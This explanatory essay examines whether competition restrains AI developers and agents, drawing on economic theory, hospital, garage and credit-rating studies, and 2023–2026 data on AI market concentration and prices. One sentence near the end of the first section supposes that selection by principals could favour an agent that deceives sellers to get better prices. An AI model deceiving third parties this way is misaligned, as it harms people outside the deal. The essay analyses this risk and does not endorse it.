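# Competition as a constraint on AI developers and AI agents

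## What does it mean for competition to hold someone in check?

Market discipline is the pressure on a seller to behave well because it would lose business by behaving badly. A café owner takes care with the coffee because regulars who are served burnt coffee will go to the café across the road. People apply the same reasoning to employers, who can lose their workers, and to governments, which can lose residents, capital or votes. On this view, competition protects people even when nobody supervises the powerful or trusts their intentions.

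Arguments about competition in artificial intelligence apply the same reasoning to both developers and agents, which are rather different. An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and sells access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks such as buying, selling or writing software over many steps, with little human direction. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The hope is that customers will drop a developer that treats them badly, that principals will drop an agent that serves them badly, and that the risk of being dropped will keep both in line. This mechanism is easiest to see in an ordinary firm.

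### From bad conduct to correction

Suppose a broadband company cuts its helpline staff and service gets worse. Some customers notice, though many never call the helpline. Some of those who notice can leave, because another company serves their street and the switching cost (what they lose in money, time, data or habit by changing supplier) is low enough to bear. Their leaving has to hurt the company if it is to respond, and a company with a subsidy or a queue of new customers may barely feel the loss. Finally, somebody in the company has to connect the lost revenue with the helpline and restore the staff. If nobody does, the company keeps shrinking and a better-run one takes over its customers.

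Those two endings involve different processes. When managers fear a loss and act to avoid it, competition works through incentives. At its best, no customer leaves, because the managers saw the threat in advance. When the company shrinks and disappears, competition works through selection. Nobody in the failing firm has to learn anything for the average quality of the remaining firms to go up. *Concepts of Competition* (Vickers, 1995), a survey of how competition promotes efficiency, discusses the two separately and adds innovation as a further channel.

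Selection works even when no one means well or understands what is going on. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be, even though no driver planned anything. Similarly, firms that make losses drop out and profitable ones remain, whatever their motives.

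Competition is a weaker guarantee of good conduct than it may sound, because a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors to survive. As Alchian put it, the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". Survival can also be luck. Alchian illustrated this with a game from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life alone is therefore poor evidence that it has done anything right. Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had left out how successful behaviour gets copied and kept up over time, and that selection is weak where competition is weak.

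Selection also removes a bad performer only after the harm is done, and even that usually takes many firms and many rounds. This is tolerable for rude helplines, but when a harm is rare and very large, competition has to prevent it almost entirely through the fear of loss.

### Exit and voice

The standard account of what dissatisfied people do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman observed that firms, parties and states all perform worse at times, and he identified two forces that can correct them. Exit is leaving a supplier, employer or government for another, or doing without. Voice is trying to change an organisation's conduct by complaint, protest, bargaining or vote. Exit is quick and needs no argument, but managers who see only falling sales don't learn the reason, as they would from a complaint. Loyalty, the attachment that makes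 people slow to leave, can keep them around long enough to complain.

Hirschman thought that exit works best on a slipping firm when some of its customers are alert to quality and others are inert. If every customer left at the first lapse, the firm would go bankrupt before it could fix anything, and if none did, it would get no warning. With a mixture, the firm learns of the problem when the alert customers leave, and the inert ones keep paying while it recovers.

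The problem is that the alert customers who leave are often the ones best able to push for improvement. A price rise first drives away customers who barely wanted the product, but Hirschman argued that a decline in quality often first drives away those who cared about quality most, since they will pay more to get it elsewhere. One of his examples was a state school in decline. The parents who care most about education, and can afford to act on it, move their children to private schools. These parents could also have told the school exactly what had gone wrong, and would have kept complaining until it changed. The school loses its best critics and, if its budget is safe, has no financial reason to respond.

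Hirschman had seen much the same in the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite stiff competition from lorries because the most demanding shippers switched to lorries and the public treasury covered the railways' losses. He concluded that in such cases a tight monopoly might be preferable to weak competition, because critical customers cannot leave.

He also described a market in which many customers leave and nothing improves. Suppose every firm in an industry has the same fault. Unhappy customers of the first firm go to the second, those of the second go to the third, and those of the third go to the first. Each firm gains about as many customers as it loses, so its managers see nothing wrong in the accounts. This kind of competition may benefit the firms, because customers keep looking for a better firm that does not exist instead of demanding that the existing ones improve.

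Exit can weaken or strengthen the voice of those who remain, depending on the case. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving prompted those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets, and Hirschman acknowledged in a 1993 article that exit and voice had worked together there.

### How many customers have to leave?

A little arithmetic shows how the steps combine. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real firm.

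A firm earns 10 on each customer. By lowering quality it can save 1 per customer, so it would earn 11 on each one who stays. Call *d* the share of customers who notice the drop, and *x* the share of those who can leave (and assume that everyone who notices and can leave does so). The firm loses *d* times *x* of its customers, and the cut pays if

11 × (1 − *d* × *x*) > 10, which means *d* × *x* < 1/11, or about 9%.

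If 20% of customers notice the cut and 40% of those can leave, the firm loses 8% of its customers and earns 10.12 for every customer it began with, up from 10, so it makes the cut. If 50% of those who notice can leave, the firm would lose 10% of its customers and earn 9.90, so the cut no longer pays. The 80% who would not have noticed the cut keep their good service because 10% of customers would have left.

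The share of customers who notice is multiplied by the share who can leave, and this matters more than the particular numbers. If 20% notice, more than about 45% of them must be able to leave. If only 5% notice, the firm can never lose more than 5% of its customers, which is not enough even if all of them are free to leave. Perfect information is also not enough if 95% of customers cannot leave. A reform that makes leaving easy will therefore achieve very little if hardly anyone can tell that they should.

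Antitrust economists do the same calculation for price rises and call the threshold the critical loss. It equals *Y* / (*Y* + *CM*), where *Y* is the price rise and *CM* is the contribution margin (price minus average variable cost), both as percentages of the original price. A firm that loses a larger share of its sales than this makes less profit than it did before the price rise. In *Recent Observations About Critical Loss Analysis*, the consulting economist Barry Harris concludes that a relatively small number of customers willing to go elsewhere may protect all the rest.

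A US appeals court relied heavily on this argument in 1999, when it refused to block a merger between the only two hospitals in Poplar Bluff, Missouri. The hospitals put their margins at 58% to 66%, so a 5% price rise would be unprofitable if 7% to 8% of patients went elsewhere. According to Harris, the patient records suggested that well over that share of patients had another hospital they could use.

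The few customers who can easily leave protect the many who can't only if the firm has to treat everyone alike. A seller that knows which customers are captive can cut quality for them alone without losing anyone. Harris answers that the seller has to identify them accurately, because it loses a sale whenever it mistakes a mobile customer for a captive one. This is a fair reply, but it gets weaker the more sellers know about their buyers.

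The formula also gives firms with higher margins a lower threshold, but that doesn't necessarily make them easier to hold in check. If the firm in the illustration earned 50 per customer instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 9% to about 2%. Daniel O'Brien and Abraham Wickelgren objected in 2003, in *A critical analysis of critical loss analysis*, that competitors who set prices independently have large margins only if their customers are not very sensitive to price, so few would leave even though the threshold is low. Harris rejects any general presumption that large margins indicate low price sensitivity. He points to take-out restaurants, whose margins over variable cost he puts at roughly 80% in very competitive markets. The threshold gives only the loss that would stop the firm, so predicting whether the firm will be stopped also requires finding out how many customers would actually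 leave.

The same calculation applies to Hirschman's customers who circulate among firms. If three similar firms all make the same cut, each loses 10% of its customers but gains about as many from the other two. Each firm then earns 11 per customer instead of 10, so losing customers no longer deters any of them from making the cut, as it would if only one firm made it.

The firm's calculation leaves out people who are not customers. Suppose the cut also does 5 worth of damage to the neighbours for every customer served. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. The firm still compares 11 × (1 − *d* × *x*) with 10, without counting the 5. Customers may even welcome the cut if the firm passes some of the saving on to them. The neighbours can complain, sue or vote, but they are not customers, so they cannot take their business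 elsewhere.

### The conditions

For competition to restrain a powerful party, then, quite a lot has to be true.

1. There are real rivals, and they do not all share the same fault. How much rivalry is enough is an old argument: John Maurice Clark proposed a standard of "workable" competition in 1940, as an alternative to the textbook's perfect competition, and economists have never agreed on the criteria for it.
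2. People can leave at a bearable cost, and have somewhere worth going. What a party gets if it walks away from a deal is its outside option, and the better the option, the stronger the party's bargaining position.
3. They can tell good conduct from bad. This is hardest with a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A seller's reputation can sometimes stand in for the buyer's own judgement.
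4. Someone has countervailing power, meaning strength on the other side of the bargain that offsets the powerful party's. A large buyer or a union can sometimes win by bargaining what its members could not win by leaving one at a time.
5. The harm falls on customers, or on others whose departure would cost the offender something.
6. The powerful party depends on the people who need protection. A shop that needs its shoppers has to care whether they come back, and a government that needs its taxpayers is in a similar position. A threat to leave is worth only what the loss would cost.

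These conditions can partly substitute for one another. For instance, strong bargaining power can make up for poor exit options. But more rivals and better-informed customers don't help bystanders, and can harm them by helping a careless firm undercut a careful one.

### Disciplining a developer and disciplining an agent

Like other companies, an AI developer fits this account because it has revenue and investors that its managers can fear losing. An AI agent has no revenue of its own, so when a principal stops using it, the developer loses the money. The agent's conduct changes only if the developer works out why the principal left and then retrains or withdraws the model.

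Selection acts on agents more directly. Principals keep the agents that serve them well and abandon the others. As with Alchian's travellers, the survivors need no fear or foresight, but they are the agents that principals like. An agent that gets its principal good prices by deceiving sellers would easily survive, because the deception harms the sellers and the principal decides whether to keep the agent.

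Competitive pressure on a developer may also fail to affect its agents, and vice versa. A developer might mishandle its customers' data but keep those customers because its agents do excellent work. Or customers might leave a developer whose model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters and others can run the model themselves. Even if that developer closed, agents that other people had built on the model would keep running.

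## Does competition make firms behave better in other industries?

Competition between English hospitals appears to have saved some lives, while competition between garages in New York appears to have kept more polluting cars on the road. The government fixed the price in both cases, so the main way to win customers was to offer what they wanted, which was good treatment for the patients and a passed emissions test for the drivers.

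### Hospitals that had to win patients

Before 2006, family doctors in England usually sent patients who needed an operation to a local hospital that had a contract with the health authority. A reform that year let patients choose from several hospitals, with information on waiting times and, from 2007, on death rates. The government had also begun to pay hospitals a fixed price per treatment, so a hospital could earn more only by treating more patients.

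Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, treated the reform as a natural experiment. It applied to every hospital at once but put little pressure on hospitals with no neighbours. The researchers compared how death rates changed between 2003 and 2007 at hospitals with many rivals and at hospitals with few, in a sample of 162. They measured rivalry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Two hospitals of equal size give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, five equal hospitals give 0.2, and a monopoly gives 1. Because a good hospital attracts patients and so changes the shares, using actual shares would confuse cause and effect. The researchers instead calculated the index from shares predicted by factors such as how far patients live from each hospital.

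Heart-attack patients were more likely to die in areas with many competing hospitals before the reform, and less likely to afterwards. A 10% lower concentration index was associated with a 2.46% lower heart-attack death rate, or about a third of a percentage point on an average rate of 13.2%. Deaths from all causes also fell, by a smaller proportion, and patients went home sooner. Spending, infection rates and waiting times did not change detectably. The researchers valued the lives saved by the reform's immediate effect on concentration at about £227 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of the health service's budget. Gaynor and colleagues published a revised version in 2013. The American Economic Association's summary of that version, *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), reports that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition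 than at those facing the least.

Ambulances take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so sicker patients can't seek out the better hospitals and spoil the comparison. But the hospitals were competing for planned operations, while the researchers counted emergency deaths, so the result depends on better management spreading through the whole hospital. It also depends partly on the statistical adjustments. Without controls for patient mix, staffing and local health, the estimate for heart-attack deaths in hospital was less than half as large and could have been due to chance, although the estimate for deaths from all causes held up.

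The finding started a bitter argument. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) had also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas after the reform. Allyson Pollock and other critics wrote on an LSE blog that such claims had no scientific basis. Cooper and colleagues replied on an LSE blog that two other research teams had reached nearly identical conclusions.

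Later work with more data gives less support to the original result. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed almost 600,000 emergency patients from 2002 to 2010. They separated different types of heart attack and stroke, which carry very different risks, and allowed the effect of age or illness on survival to change over time. The reform cut deaths after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, though the margin of error almost included zero. For heart attacks and strokes, they found no statistically significant effect overall.

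The results were worse for planned operations, where patients do choose their hospital. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that hospitals with more rivals reduced quality for hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. They think the likely reason is that the fixed price left these hospitals with larger losses on the operations. The theory behind the reform always held that competition at a fixed price raises quality only if the price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, since a hospital that loses money on each operation has no reason to attract more patients.

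The same health service had tried competition in the 1990s, with negotiated prices and very little information about quality. Studies reviewed by Moscelli and colleagues found that hospitals facing more competition in that decade had higher heart-attack mortality. Health authorities could compare prices much more easily than death rates, so hospitals had more to gain from cutting prices than from lowering death rates. The English evidence suggests that competition can improve care when the price is fixed high enough and quality is visible. The size of the improvement is uncertain and may be close to zero for heart attacks.

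Evidence from ordinary companies is more consistent, but it concerns efficiency. In *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996), the economist Stephen Nickell studied about 670 British companies and found that total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital a firm uses) grew significantly faster in firms with more competitors or smaller excess profits. Nickell called the earlier evidence weak and the theoretical case "not overwhelming". He also suggested that competition may work mainly through selection, as in Alchian's account.

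Dryden, Nickell and Nicolitsas (1996), in *What makes firms perform well?*, found a similar link in about 580 British manufacturers. They also found that productivity grew faster in firms with heavy interest payments or a dominant outside shareholder from the financial sector, and some evidence that these two pressures could substitute for competition. Owners and lenders can evidently keep managers from slacking. But a factory can raise its productivity while polluting the river, so none of this is evidence of how competitive firms treat anyone other than their customers and investors.

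### Customers who want the rules bent

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied vehicle emissions testing in New York State, which requires drivers to have their cars tested and licenses private garages to do it. The state sets the fee, which was then about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages make much more from servicing and repairs, which can come to over $2,000 a year per car, so they want drivers to come back. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

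Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, and counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each one. One more nearby rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the effect of the average one, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival.

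The researchers never saw a mechanic cheat, so they had to rule out innocent explanations, such as garages clustering where cars are in better condition or learning legitimate tricks from one another. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a telephone company, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby. The researchers also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. The rules let cars built in 2000 or earlier take the test with two self-checks incomplete but allowed newer cars only one, so the trick is easier with older cars. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, which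 is hard to explain innocently.

Garages in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. New garages could not offer an introductory discount because the fee was fixed, and 40% of them closed within a year. The state did enforce the rules, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Garages still had reason to be lenient because drivers rewarded leniency, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in which garage a driver used.

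Fixed fees may have made this worse by leaving garages with fewer honest ways to compete, but the problem also occurs where firms set their own prices, as carmakers do. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study whose models link fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

A credit rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the rating, but the company that issues the bonds usually pays for it. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share (*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011). Where Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults and matched bond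 yields less closely. Bennett and colleagues point out that an issuer can see a generous rating as good quality, even though it gives the market less accurate information.

Becker and Milbourn's result is contested. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) argued that the industries where Fitch gained share also differed from the rest in other ways. Once they allowed for those differences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Han Xia (2014) studied the arrival of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones began covering it. If both Xia and Becker and Milbourn are right, a new competitor can raise or lower quality, depending on who pays it.

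Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues found in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023) that competition made people behave slightly worse on average. They invited research teams to design experiments on the question, picked 45 of the designs, and randomly assigned about 18,000 online participants among them. The average effect was a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a typical participant from the middle of the range to about the 47th percentile. Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so the result of one experiment is a poor guide to the result of another. The experiments tested individuals for small stakes, not companies with staff and shareholders, but an effect this small and uneven gives no reason to think that competition makes people behave worse in every setting. Behaviour probably depends more on what competitors are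 rewarded for than on competition itself.

### The customer at the margin

Even when a firm's choices affect only its customers, it may not give them the quality they want as a group. Michael Spence showed why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A seller that charges everyone the same price cares most about the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. Loyal customers will stay anyway, so the seller gains little by pleasing them.

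In symbols, let *P*(*x*, *q*) be the price at which a firm can sell *x* units of quality *q*. This is what the marginal customer will pay. When the firm improves quality slightly, that customer will pay *P*<sub>*q*</sub> more, and the firm can collect this amount from all *x* buyers. It therefore improves quality as long as

*x* × *P*<sub>*q*</sub>(*x*, *q*) > the extra cost.

The total benefit to customers is the number of customers, *x*, times the average value they place on the improvement. The firm judges the improvement correctly only if the marginal customer values quality as much as the average customer does.

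Suppose a firm has 100 customers and earns 30 on each. A safety feature would cost 3 per customer. Ninety regulars would each value it at 5, and ten waverers would each value it at 1. If the firm adds the feature and raises its price by 1, it keeps everyone but loses 2 per customer. If it raises the price by 5, it gains 180 from the regulars but loses 300 because the waverers leave. So it leaves the feature out, although the customers together value it at 460 and it would cost only 300. The firm may also add something worth less than it costs. If the waverers would pay 5 for a flashy extra that also costs 3 per customer, and the regulars value it at only 1, the firm can profit by adding it and raising everyone's price by 5, provided that the regulars stay. The extra would be worth 140 to the customers and cost 300 to provide.

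Spence was writing about a monopolist, but his reasoning applies to any seller that has some control over its price and whose customers differ. It also qualifies the argument that a few customers who readily switch sellers protect everyone else, because they do so only as far as they want the same things as the others. The New York garages, for example, were lenient to the customers they might lose. Owners of luxury cars shopped around less than other drivers, and competition did not raise their pass rate.

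Most of this evidence fits the rule that competition makes firms better at giving paying customers what they want and can see. The hip replacements suggest that the customers must also be worth attracting, and firms give more weight to customers who might leave than to those who won't.

### Who pays, who sees and who is harmed in AI

None of these studies measured AI developers, so applying the rule to them is an argument by analogy. The analogy is strongest where the customer pays, can see the quality and bears most of the harm from poor quality. For example, a company that pays for an AI agent to write software can check whether the software runs and how much it cost. Competition should work about as well here as it did for the firms Nickell studied. It should also discourage developers from making models that refuse harmless requests, because users notice refusals immediately.

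The hospital reform does not carry over fully to AI developers. The NHS fixed prices, so a careful hospital could not lose patients to a cheaper one, and a public body counted deaths at every hospital in the same way. AI developers set their own prices, so if one spends heavily on safety that customers cannot see, a rival can skip the expense and charge less. In this respect, AI is closer to the NHS of the 1990s. The hip and knee result may also apply, because a user who pays a flat monthly fee can cost more to serve than the fee brings in, and a developer has little reason to compete for that user by raising quality.

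Of these industries, the garages most closely resemble AI developers handling requests that would harm someone else. A user who wants help with a scam prefers a compliant model, just as a driver prefers a lenient mechanic, and the scam's victim is not the developer's customer. The New York evidence also suggests watching new developers, because they have few users and may not survive long enough to need a reputation.

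However, there are two reasons to expect less of this in AI than in emissions testing. First, almost every driver wants to pass, while most people who use a chatbot don't want to defraud anyone, and some would rather not deal with a company that helps fraudsters. Second, a garage can cheat for one customer in private, whereas outsiders can test a public model and report what it will do. Much depends on how many of the customers a developer might win or lose want leniency, because by Spence's argument, these customers matter more than their number suggests.

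The buyer of an AI system may also not be its user. An employer might buy an AI tool because it cuts costs, even if staff find it unreliable and its errors harm the employer's clients. Competition then serves the employer first, and staff and clients benefit only if the employer notices and cares about their complaints.

Experience with credit ratings suggests that independent evaluators may not solve these problems by testing AI models and publishing the results. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, having more evaluators could lead to easier tests, as Becker and Milbourn found with ratings. Xia's findings suggest that it would help to have at least one evaluator paid by the people who rely on the results, such as business customers or insurers.

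## How much rivalry is there among AI developers?

Customers who are unhappy with an AI developer can switch only if another developer's models are good enough. Switching away from OpenAI was hard in 2023, because its GPT-4 model was well ahead of everything else on sale. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, and at least seven other developers were less than a year behind them.

### How long a lead lasts

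The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's 2026 report on Epoch's analysis, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

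Epoch counts models, though, so a developer can overtake itself, as OpenAI did when o1 passed o1-mini. That doesn't help a customer who wants to leave OpenAI. The gap between developers is more informative. The table gives the best score for each of nine developers among models released up to June 2026. The last column converts the gap into months, using Epoch AI's estimate that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

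| Developer | Best-scoring model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
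| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

The order is less certain than it looks. Epoch's margins of error are wide enough that Google's model could be level with OpenAI's.

Users have also found the leading models similar in quality. On a leaderboard where people choose the better of two models' answers, the top model in November 2024 would have beaten the fourth-ranked developer's model only about 58% of the time (Korinek and Vipra, *Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024).

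Customers can also turn to open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be closer to seven months, so the length of the lag depends on how one measures it. Some open models can run on a home computer. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the most capable models of the day.

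### Shares and prices

Nine capable developers provide little competition if one of them has nearly all the customers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which the hospital researchers used, measures how concentrated a market is. Antitrust agencies usually calculate it from percentages, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 instead of 1. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%.

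The index squares each firm's share, so it depends mostly on the largest firm's share. OpenAI contributed 65² = 4,225 points in 2023 and 34² = 1,156 in 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. That number rose from about 2.2 to 4.8. The four largest firms still had 81% of the market in 2026, down from about 95%.

Du calls this "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The US antitrust agencies lowered their threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. The shares are best treated as rough, since the three datasets Du describes cover prices, training costs and model features, not sales.

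Prices have fallen much faster than concentration. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Du notes that OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, while Google charged $0.10 for a far better model in 2025. Prices of cheap models halved roughly every 1.1 years, but Du found no steady decline among the most expensive ones.

A new rival undercutting the existing price is stronger evidence of rivalry than falling prices alone, because a monopolist may also lower its prices when its costs fall. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, at $0.55 per million tokens. OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, which works in a similar way. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell such a model for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive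 to run. That doesn't necessarily follow, because DeepSeek may have had a cheaper method or sold at a loss, but either way o1's customers had a much cheaper alternative.

### What customers did on OpenRouter

The most detailed evidence on what customers buy comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app makers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked it through 2025 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. The number of models that had appeared there grew from 253 to 651, the number of organisations that had made them from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for customers from 27 to 90. Most of this growth came from open-weight models. Only ten organisations made closed models, a number unchanged since April.

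The leaders changed often. Anthropic's share of usage peaked at 50% early in the year, Google then rose to just over 40%, and xAI narrowed the gap with both after releasing a coding model in late August. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

But a developer can lose market share without losing any business. When xAI's coding model arrived, Demirer and colleagues found no immediate drop in the use of other models, which suggests that much of its usage was new. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took usage from older versions. Losing existing customers is what disciplines a developer, and that happened less than the changes in market leadership suggest.

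The price data support the same conclusion. At the same measured intelligence, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones, yet most customers paid for closed models. Demirer and colleagues put the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30% in their introduction, but their monthly figures rise from about 25% in January to 45% in August and fall back to 25% by December. To explain the preference for closed models, they suggest that the intelligence score may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may worry about privacy, reputation and support. In either case, developers of closed models can charge several times the price of an apparently equal rival and keep most of the market. Lisk (2026), who studied how customers substitute between models on OpenRouter, also warns that falling prices do not show that customers regard models as interchangeable.

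A later version of the paper (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) keeps the main findings on entry, prices and turnover. The open-weight share has probably risen since the original data ended. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*, cites a CNBC investigation that found Chinese models, many of them open-weight, made up at least 30% of business usage on OpenRouter in every week from 8 February 2026. Token counts can mislead, however, because cheap models attract bulk work. On a similar service run by Vercel, DeepSeek led by tokens in 2026 while Anthropic received more than half of the spending, according to *The State of AI*.

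OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. MIT Sloan reports that it handles about 1% of world spending on running AI models. Its users are disproportionately young technology companies, and almost half of recent usage was for programming. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy directly from a developer. The data probably make the market look more competitive than it is, since customers who expect to switch models have the most reason to use a marketplace built for switching. Demirer and colleagues caution against treating market shares on OpenRouter as global shares. They confirmed many of their findings with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers are probably more established firms, but Azure offered a narrower set of models.

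### Will the market narrow?

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described competition among AI developers as fierce but doubted that it would last, mainly because of costs. Training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, so a developer with more customers spends less per customer.

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion a year to develop and $10 a year per customer to run, and 100 million people want one. A single developer would spend $2 billion, or $20 per customer. Two developers that split the customers equally would each spend $1.5 billion, or $30 per customer. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it at a lower cost than two or more could. If the two developers compete on price, each gains by undercutting the other until the price approaches $10, where neither recovers its development costs. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought that developers'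 prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models.

Training costs are also growing. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on computing for frontier models roughly triples each year. If customers' payments across the market leave $6 billion a year after running costs, and each developer spends $1 billion a year on training, the market can support six developers. If training costs then triple every year while the $6 billion doubles, the market can support four developers after one year and only two after the second. Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether training costs or the money available to cover them will grow faster in practice.

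They also worry about tipping, in which a firm's small lead helps it gain a larger one until it has most of the market. Many digital platform markets tipped after years of fierce, unprofitable competition. One cause was network effects, where a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. These matter less for AI, since a person using ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up. But users are slow to switch, their data improves the models somewhat, and a developer with better AI may use it to build the next model sooner. If this last advantage becomes large enough, the leader could keep widening its lead.

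Another concern is vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production or sale. Google and Microsoft can put AI into email and office software that people already use, and suppliers of chips and cloud computing may be able to squeeze developers that depend on them.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that followers don't have to match the leader's spending. Each further gain in ability takes much more computing than the last, so a developer that accepts being slightly behind saves most of the cost. Training methods also improve, so any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. They expect followers to keep matching the frontier about six months late. Du estimates that it cost $340 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million to train DeepSeek-V3, which shows how large the savings could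 be. Such estimates usually leave out trial runs, as Korinek and Vipra point out, so the full cost of catching up is higher.

Goldstein and Salib also think user data has lost much of its importance. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. This depends more on how well engineers design the problems than on how many people use the product. Goldstein and Salib would not intervene in the industry for now, even if some market power developed, because the prospect of profit encourages investment in innovation.

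Much of this disagreement is about which market matters. Goldstein and Salib accept that the frontier has only three players, "maybe three and a half", but argue that the market for advanced AI is much wider. Epoch's figures support them for any customer content with a model several months old, but a customer who needs the best model available has far fewer options.

The supply of cheap alternatives also depends on a few companies' decisions. Goldstein and Salib name Meta and Alibaba's Qwen among the open followers, but neither company released the parameters of its best-scoring model in Epoch's table. The highest-scoring open-weight models in the table all come from three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The argument about user data does not remove the worry that the leader's own AI will speed up its research. So far, though, no developer has kept a clear lead for long.

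### Could a newcomer keep the leaders honest?

Even a firm with no rivals may behave well if it fears that one will appear. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982). If an airline that is alone on a route charged high fares, another airline with a spare plane could start flying the route at lower fares, take the passengers, and move the plane elsewhere once the first airline cut its prices. Knowing this, the first airline keeps its fares low from the start.

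The threat of entry works only under demanding conditions. A newcomer must have access to the same technology and customers as the existing firm. It must have no sunk costs, which are costs it cannot recover when it leaves. And it must be able to make its profit before the existing firm responds.

Korinek and Vipra call frontier AI contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, and point out that xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. This shows that entry is possible, at least for a company with Elon Musk's money and his social network's data. But the market doesn't meet the stricter conditions for contestability, which are that a company can leave without losing its investment and that existing developers are slow to respond to entrants. A failed developer can sell or rent out its chips, but it can't recover the money it spent on training, and its model may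 soon be out of date. OpenAI has repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place on the leaderboard.

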